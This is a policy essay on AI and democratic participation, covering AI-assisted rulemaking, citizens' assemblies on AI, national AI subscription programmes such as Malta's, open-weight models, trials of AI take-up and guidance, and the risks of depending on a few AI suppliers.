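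Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, because it follows attitudes to AI rather than education or income. Neither education nor income predicted interest in taking part, whoever ran the forum, but political interest and enjoyment of difficult thinking did. The study measured only stated interest, so education and income may still matter when people have to give up time to take part.

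The new divide may also overlap with older ones. In the American survey by Gottfried and colleagues, upper-income people were twice as likely as lower-income people to expect AI to be good for them. If the German pattern holds in the United States, AI-run forums could put off more poor people than rich ones. The problem is worse for a forum about AI itself, because the people most worried about the technology would be the least likely to take part.

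The German result seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiment, in which people liked what the AI produced, but those people had already agreed to take part and had seen the tool work, while the German respondents were reacting to a description. Experience with the tool may reduce the penalty, but not for people who never attend. The Swiss assembly avoided the problem by deliberating without AI, and its members asked that everyone remain free to choose whether to use it.

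### An AI layer for notice-and-comment

Choosing participants by lot suits broad questions, but most binding rules in the United States still go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies build AI into this process in three layers.

1. **Explanation.** The agency publishes a plain account of what the rule changes, whom it affects, what trade-offs it involves and which alternatives the agency considered. A chatbot answers questions and cites the documents behind each answer. Its answers have no legal force.
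2. **Structured commenting.** The system helps people work out how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. It also tells them if they have no relevant objection. Anyone can still send an ordinary letter.
3. **Aggregation.** The agency uses AI to group comments by the issues they raise, and answers each group. It counts form letters as a sign of public concern but not as separate evidence, and discloses how it weights different kinds of comment.

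The woman beside the data centre could ask the chatbot which clause governs night-time testing of the generators. She could then learn that the agency wants evidence on how often they run, and attach her notes. If Fan and Yao are right that inequality in rulemaking arises mainly because few people can find and contest the clauses that matter, this help addresses its main cause.

People have to know about a proposal before they can respond to it. The article suggests that AI could alert members of Congress to rules that interest them, but members of the public would have to find its public interface themselves. Sending a notice to every household within a mile of a data centre might do more for equality than a better chatbot.

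The article acknowledges that well-funded parties will buy better systems and learn to exploit the government's, but argues that ordinary people may gain more because those parties already dominate and have less room to improve. This is plausible but untested. In the experiment by Arsenault and Kreps, AI help did not narrow the gap in comment quality between education groups.

The agency would also control the chatbot that explains its proposal, and could use it to play down costs or make a weak case for the alternatives. The article therefore suggests a legal duty to give the strongest case for credible alternatives, with outside reviewers checking samples of the chatbot's answers. To deter fake comments, it proposes checking that each comes from a real person.

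The choice of supplier is especially awkward when the rule is about AI. The article suggests that agencies build their chatbots with help from frontier developers. A company subject to a rule on safety testing could then supply the model that explains that rule to the public. Weinberg warns that public bodies often lack the staff to evaluate what vendors sell them and seldom use their audit rights well. Both recommend building some of these systems publicly, which would cost more at first but avoid this conflict of interest.

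### Power, numbers and control of the agenda

The most common objection to participation on these terms is that those in charge can ignore it. The record partly supports this. Participants led Anthropic to adopt a principle and OpenAI to change some wording, but each company decided how much influence they had. Arnstein's evidence suggests that polite requests for more influence will not work. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in one federal programme shared significant power with residents, and all but one did so because of angry demands from citizens.

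Fung replies that advice can matter without formal power. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 could only make recommendations, but its report attracted so much public support that politicians could not easily ignore it. Ireland offers a closer precedent. A citizens' assembly there recommended changing the abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent assembly. Either assembly would be stronger if the government had to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date.

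How much authority to hand over also depends on the decision. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens can set norms for safety and responsibility but are poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure. Diagnosis takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous. The division resembles the limited delegation to experts that Dahl accepted.

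A second objection is that these groups are too small to represent a country. Even with a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points for 40 people and 7 points for 202. Small groups can also leave out a minority entirely. If 2 percent of the population live close to a data centre, a random group of 40 has a 45 percent chance of including none of them, while a group of 202 has a less than 2 percent chance.

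Defenders answer that a mini-public is meant to find out what people think after studying a subject, and that an ordinary poll can measure how many agree. Organisers can also reserve places for those most affected. Weinberg hopes that AI will allow tens of thousands of people to deliberate, and points to Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. But if anyone may respond, the participants are again self-selected, and AI summaries tend to lose minority views. Weinberg would bar any tool that protects dissenting opinions less well than human summarisers do.

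The hardest objection to answer is that the convenor can shape the result without anyone noticing. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. They did not know that free health insurance was an option, and might have chosen differently if they had. Similarly, OpenAI's prompts covered how a model should answer, so participants could not say whether the company should release it. In the experiment by Vuk and colleagues, 66 experts supplied the list of arguments, and the bot could not raise anything they had left out.

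Some safeguards exist. OpenAI published its data, so others can check its interpretation. The Swiss organisers hired an independent association to design the process and let participants choose the issues. Even so, one of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for research, which would benefit institutions like its host. The participants may have trusted universities, as 57 percent of people in the earlier survey did, but the report doesn't show whether they would have proposed the same thing under a different host.

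A legislature would be a better convenor than AI developers for citizens' assemblies on decisions about those developers, because it can require the government to respond and can turn recommendations into law. It could also give participants a budget to hire advisers of their own choosing, which Arnstein thought mattered most for people facing experts. Companies could still lobby the same legislators after the assembly ended.

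## What wider access and training can and cannot do

Another proposed remedy leaves consultations and legislatures as they are, and tries to give more people good AI tools and the skill to use them. Supporters often call this democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

- Democratising use makes it easier for many people to use AI.
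- Democratising development lets more people help to design, build or adapt AI systems.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI companies earn.
- Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about all of these.

Sharing the profits from AI more widely can leave control over it unchanged. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. The donations would spread the money without giving anyone a say in which models the company releases.

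Wider access can also conflict with democratic control. A model used to discover medicines could also be used to discover new toxins, so voters might want only licensed researchers to use it. Following their wishes would make governance more democratic but limit who can use the model, though everyone could still benefit from the medicines.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence, because wider access is good only if the people affected want it. That seems right in principle, but some people are better able than others to make their wishes known. Wider use of AI could help people express their wishes and so make governance fairer, if access programmes reach those who need them.

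The main proposals differ in who pays and who controls the model:

| Proposal | Who pays | What people receive | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum of AI use | AI companies through a levy, or an existing public fund | A monthly allowance of tokens | The company each person chooses |
| National subscription | The government, at a price it may not disclose | A paid service for a limited time | The supplier |
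| Publicly built model | Taxpayers, sometimes with help from volunteers | A model designed for public use | The project that builds it |
| Open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run | The developer pays for training, and users pay for computing | The model's files | Whoever runs a copy |

### Paying for everyone's use

In Tech Policy Press, the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a "token floor" for every American. The US Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and people could spend their monthly allowance with any certified provider. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of large developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises broadband.

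Frazier does not say how large the allowance should be, and the cost depends heavily on its size. At the retail price of $20 a month, subscriptions for about 270 million adults would cost roughly $65 billion a year. The Universal Service Fund spends about $8 billion a year, so the whole fund would buy only about $2.50 of AI a month per adult. Bulk discounts and falling prices would reduce the cost, and so would the many allowances that went unused.

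Malta has gone further than any proposal in the United States. In May 2026, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced that citizens who completed a course on AI would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot (OpenAI, 2026). The University of Malta developed the course, which takes about two hours, according to Malta Daily's *Free Year Of ChatGPT Plus Or Microsoft Copilot For Everyone*. Residents aged 14 and over can join, and may choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead.

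The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that after seven weeks, 15,839 people had finished the course and received a subscription. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished by early November. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* gives the number of eligible residents as about 574,000, so roughly 6 percent of them had finished.

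Malta's programme has grown fast in less than six months, but that doesn't show it narrowed any gap. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that 46.5 percent of the population already used generative AI before the programme began. Many of the 32,000 participants may be existing users who now have a better version for free. To find out, the government would need to compare participants' education, income and earlier use of AI with those of everyone else.

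The agreement also shows how a country can get more people using AI without giving them more say in how it is governed. An opposition member of parliament, Darren Carabott, asked the economy minister to put the contract before parliament. The minister refused in November, saying it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. The minister's answer did not include the price. Maltese citizens can therefore use ChatGPT Plus for a year without knowing what their government promised OpenAI in return.

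Programmes differ in whether they target people who are likely to be behind. Malaysia's government is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, as The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reports. In American surveys, young adults are already among the heaviest users of chatbots, so the programme could widen the age gap in chatbot use if usage in Malaysia is similar.

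*An inclusive digital future for older people* (HelpAge International, 2026) describes a pilot that introduced AI to more than 4,000 older people in 110 Indian villages. In Britain, the minister Narayan told Parliament that an £11.9 million digital inclusion fund had supported 85 community projects in England, and that projects teaching AI skills included one for older people in Westminster (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

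Companies run such programmes too. Koh (2026), in *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers, merchants*, reports that OpenAI and Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, have begun a two-year programme in Singapore. About 50 female drivers and delivery riders attended the first workshop. Gig workers have no employer to buy them a subscription, so they may benefit more than office staff. But the figures for all these programmes measure money or participants, not whether anyone became better at dealing with officials.

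### Models that the public builds or can download

A government could instead pay for a model of its own. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Over 1,000 volunteers built it in about a year, with funding from the French government and coordination by Hugging Face. In 2025, Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released another such model, Apertus, along with the details of how they trained it.

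Public funding lets a project serve languages and needs that offer little profit, but it does not make the project's model as capable as a commercial one. A resident who wants help with a 300-page proposal may reasonably prefer the more capable one. The BLOOM project also widened participation in development mainly among people who already knew how to build AI.

Open-weight models offer more protection against losing access. A newspaper in Nairobi that had downloaded one could have kept running it when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable offline. However, running a model takes computing power, which for the largest models costs far more than a household can afford. Most people would use a copy hosted by a company, though they could choose among several hosts.

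The same independence makes open-weight models difficult to govern. In 2023, to prevent misuse, Meta shared the files of its LLaMA model only with researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them about a week later. Google published a technique for imitating visual styles but withheld the code. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, and released the result. Releasing a model's files lets more people use and develop it, but if voters later decide that the model is too dangerous for general use, no law can recall every copy.

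### Who takes up free access

A hospital trial in China shows how far free access can fall short of general use. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered a medical chatbot to some patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan. These patients received a personal link as soon as they booked an appointment online, usually about a day before the visit, and the hospital sent a message encouraging them to use it.

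Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17 percent) of the 5,828 visits for which they had access. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The chatbot was free and required no course, so neither price nor a training requirement can explain why patients did not use it before most visits. Many patients were farmers, and most probably had little experience with AI, so the trial is a useful test of what happens when people are offered a free tool they did not ask for.

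The trial also found that access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points on average, which implies a fall of about 27 points among patients who used it. The same doctors' patients who lacked access saw no change. Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal access may lead directly to unequal benefits, though they do not claim that fewer prescriptions made patients better off. Better rules, by contrast, also benefit people who never used AI.

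A free programme could even widen the gap if take-up is selective. To estimate this effect, the table applies the gains measured in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues to NORC's rates of personal use, and adds three invented programmes. It shows the gap between education groups in standard deviations.

| Effect of the programme | Use, higher education | Use, lower education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
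| No programme | 78% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Use rises by 10 points in the lower group only | 78% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Use rises by 10 points in both groups | 88% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Use rises by 10 points in the higher group and 5 in the lower | 88% | 55% | 0.60 |

A programme that reaches only less educated people narrows the gap about three times as much as one that raises use equally. If better educated people respond twice as strongly, the gap grows slightly, even though more people in both groups use AI. These figures are based on the assumption that new users gain as much as the participants in Argentina did.

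Much of a universal subsidy could also go to people who already pay for AI. In Britain, the top fifth of earners are almost twice as likely as the bottom fifth to do so, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. A free subscription would save existing subscribers money without changing what they can do. Governments could avoid some of this waste by working through libraries, unions and advice centres, which already know people who need help.

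### Whether guidance narrows the gap

Gallegos (2026) notes in *Guidance Over Adoption* that programmes that give pupils computers have mostly had little or no effect on learning. In the second half of 2025, he ran two trials in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. The trials compared encouraging students to use an AI assistant with showing them how to use it well. Every student could use the assistant, which Gallegos had built from the course materials.

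Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received three messages that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to try it. Among the 303 students in the analysis, the messages raised the share who used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from about 51 percent. Marks did not clearly change, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

Before the final exam, Gallegos drew a new random group of about half the students and sent them three emails advising them to have the assistant work through problems step by step and set practice questions, and to check its answers. In this trial of 289 students, the guidance raised exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations and the pass rate from 65 percent to about 78 percent. Among business students, whose exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, the improvement came on the written questions and not on the multiple-choice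 ones.

This result is encouraging because three emails cost almost nothing. But the difference between the two estimates (0.05 and 0.22) could be due to chance, and students had more reason to work hard for the final than for the midterm. The trial also doesn't show whether guidance narrows gaps between social classes, because about three-quarters of the students had attended private schools and Gallegos's main results are averages for the whole group.

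In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) studied differences between users. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and gave them a 15-question test on machine learning and language models. Those who answered fewer than eight questions correctly counted as novices. All the students then had to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning about language models. One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model.

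On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 and the group without AI averaged 0.48, a statistically significant difference. However, 20 people had dropped out of the group without AI, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group, so the remaining participants may not have been comparable.

Students with better grades or more prior knowledge of the subject gained no more from ChatGPT than others. The students who gained most had higher "AI interaction competence", which means skill at writing precise requests, checking the answers and refining them. Novices gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill. It is not entirely clear how the researchers measured it, because the paper describes it in one place as students' own assessment and in another as inferred from their behaviour.

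Anand and Idan also gave different kinds of support to randomly chosen novices who were using ChatGPT:

| Support for novices | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A list of essential topics and the order in which to study them | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| A fourth hour of study each day | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The list of topics raised the average score by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced the spread of scores by more than a third. It seemed to help most where skill at interacting with AI was low. An extra hour a day made no difference. This suggests that not knowing what to ask held novices back more than a lack of time did.

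These results are weaker evidence than the paper's conclusions imply. The list's effect on average scores and the finding about who benefited most both fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The groups were probably small, since only the novices in the ChatGPT group received support and the researchers divided them four ways. Anand and Idan recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and state that these can raise the performance of the weakest users, but their experiment tested a list of topics, not training sessions.

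A list is still a promising idea for public consultations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a plain account of each rule, and a one-page version of that account could do the same job. It would cost far less than a subscription for everyone, and it would also help people who do not use AI.

### The precedent of broadband

The internet also made it easier to contact officials but did little to close the class gap in participation. Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2010), in *Weapon of the Strong?*, used an American survey from 2008 to compare political acts online and offline. Donating to candidates, contacting officials and signing petitions depended on social class as much online as offline, even among people with internet access, so connecting everybody would not have removed the gap. Young adults were a partial exception, as the internet seemed to reduce their usual lack of participation.

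Broadband may even have widened the gap in voting. In *Internet and Politics*, Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) found that its spread across Britain lowered turnout in local elections, most among less educated and younger people. They attribute this to people spending less time with newspapers and radio, which carried more news. They also found suggestive evidence that local governments then spent less on services aimed at less educated voters.

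The effect of access on political participation can change as political groups learn to use a technology. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) found that broadband at first reduced turnout in Italian national elections, but that the effect reversed once new political movements began to organise online. People had the same technology in both phases, but political groups used it to recruit them only in the second.

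Wider access to AI might achieve more than wider access to broadband did, because AI can draft a letter to an official. But the broadband studies suggest that motivation and recruitment will matter at least as much as access.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

People with subsidised AI still depend on the few companies that make the best models, which is the most serious objection to relying on wider access. A company can raise its price when a free year ends, change how its model behaves or withdraw the model. A government that pays for the subscriptions may also become reluctant to regulate a supplier its citizens rely on.

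A supplier can also influence users through the answers its model gives. The chatbot in the Chinese hospital recommended diagnostic tests without caution in 94.5 percent of the replies that discussed them, but did so for antibiotics in only 7.8 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug could lead to a lawsuit, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The pattern may have been good for some patients, but it affected what doctors prescribed, and most patients had no way to know that the advice favoured tests over antibiotics. A chatbot that explains a proposed rule on AI could similarly favour its developer's interests, though the hospital trial is not evidence that any chatbot does.

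Frazier would let people take their allowance to any certified provider. He criticises Sam Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of the computing power behind an OpenAI model, because it would leave one company in control. Choice protects people against a single bad supplier, but it helps less if all the leading suppliers want the same rule. A levy on those suppliers' revenue would also give everyone who receives tokens a small interest in the companies' growth.

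Supporters of wider access reply that people need to use AI to judge it. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a source is better able to evaluate a company's claims about reliability. Dahl thought democratic control depends on citizens being able to judge experts. A course can add to that understanding. Seychell, in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme*, describes the Maltese course as independent of any vendor, even though it leads to a subscription from one of two companies. Heavy use also doesn't seem to make young Americans uncritical of AI.

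The reply is convincing for the products that people use themselves, but much weaker for the decisions that matter most in democratic oversight. People cannot learn from a year of ChatGPT Plus how a developer tests its unreleased models, or what a contract with the government contains. But a government that buys AI for a whole country has bargaining power that individual subscribers lack. It could refuse to sign unless the supplier agreed to publish the contract and give independent evaluators access to its models.
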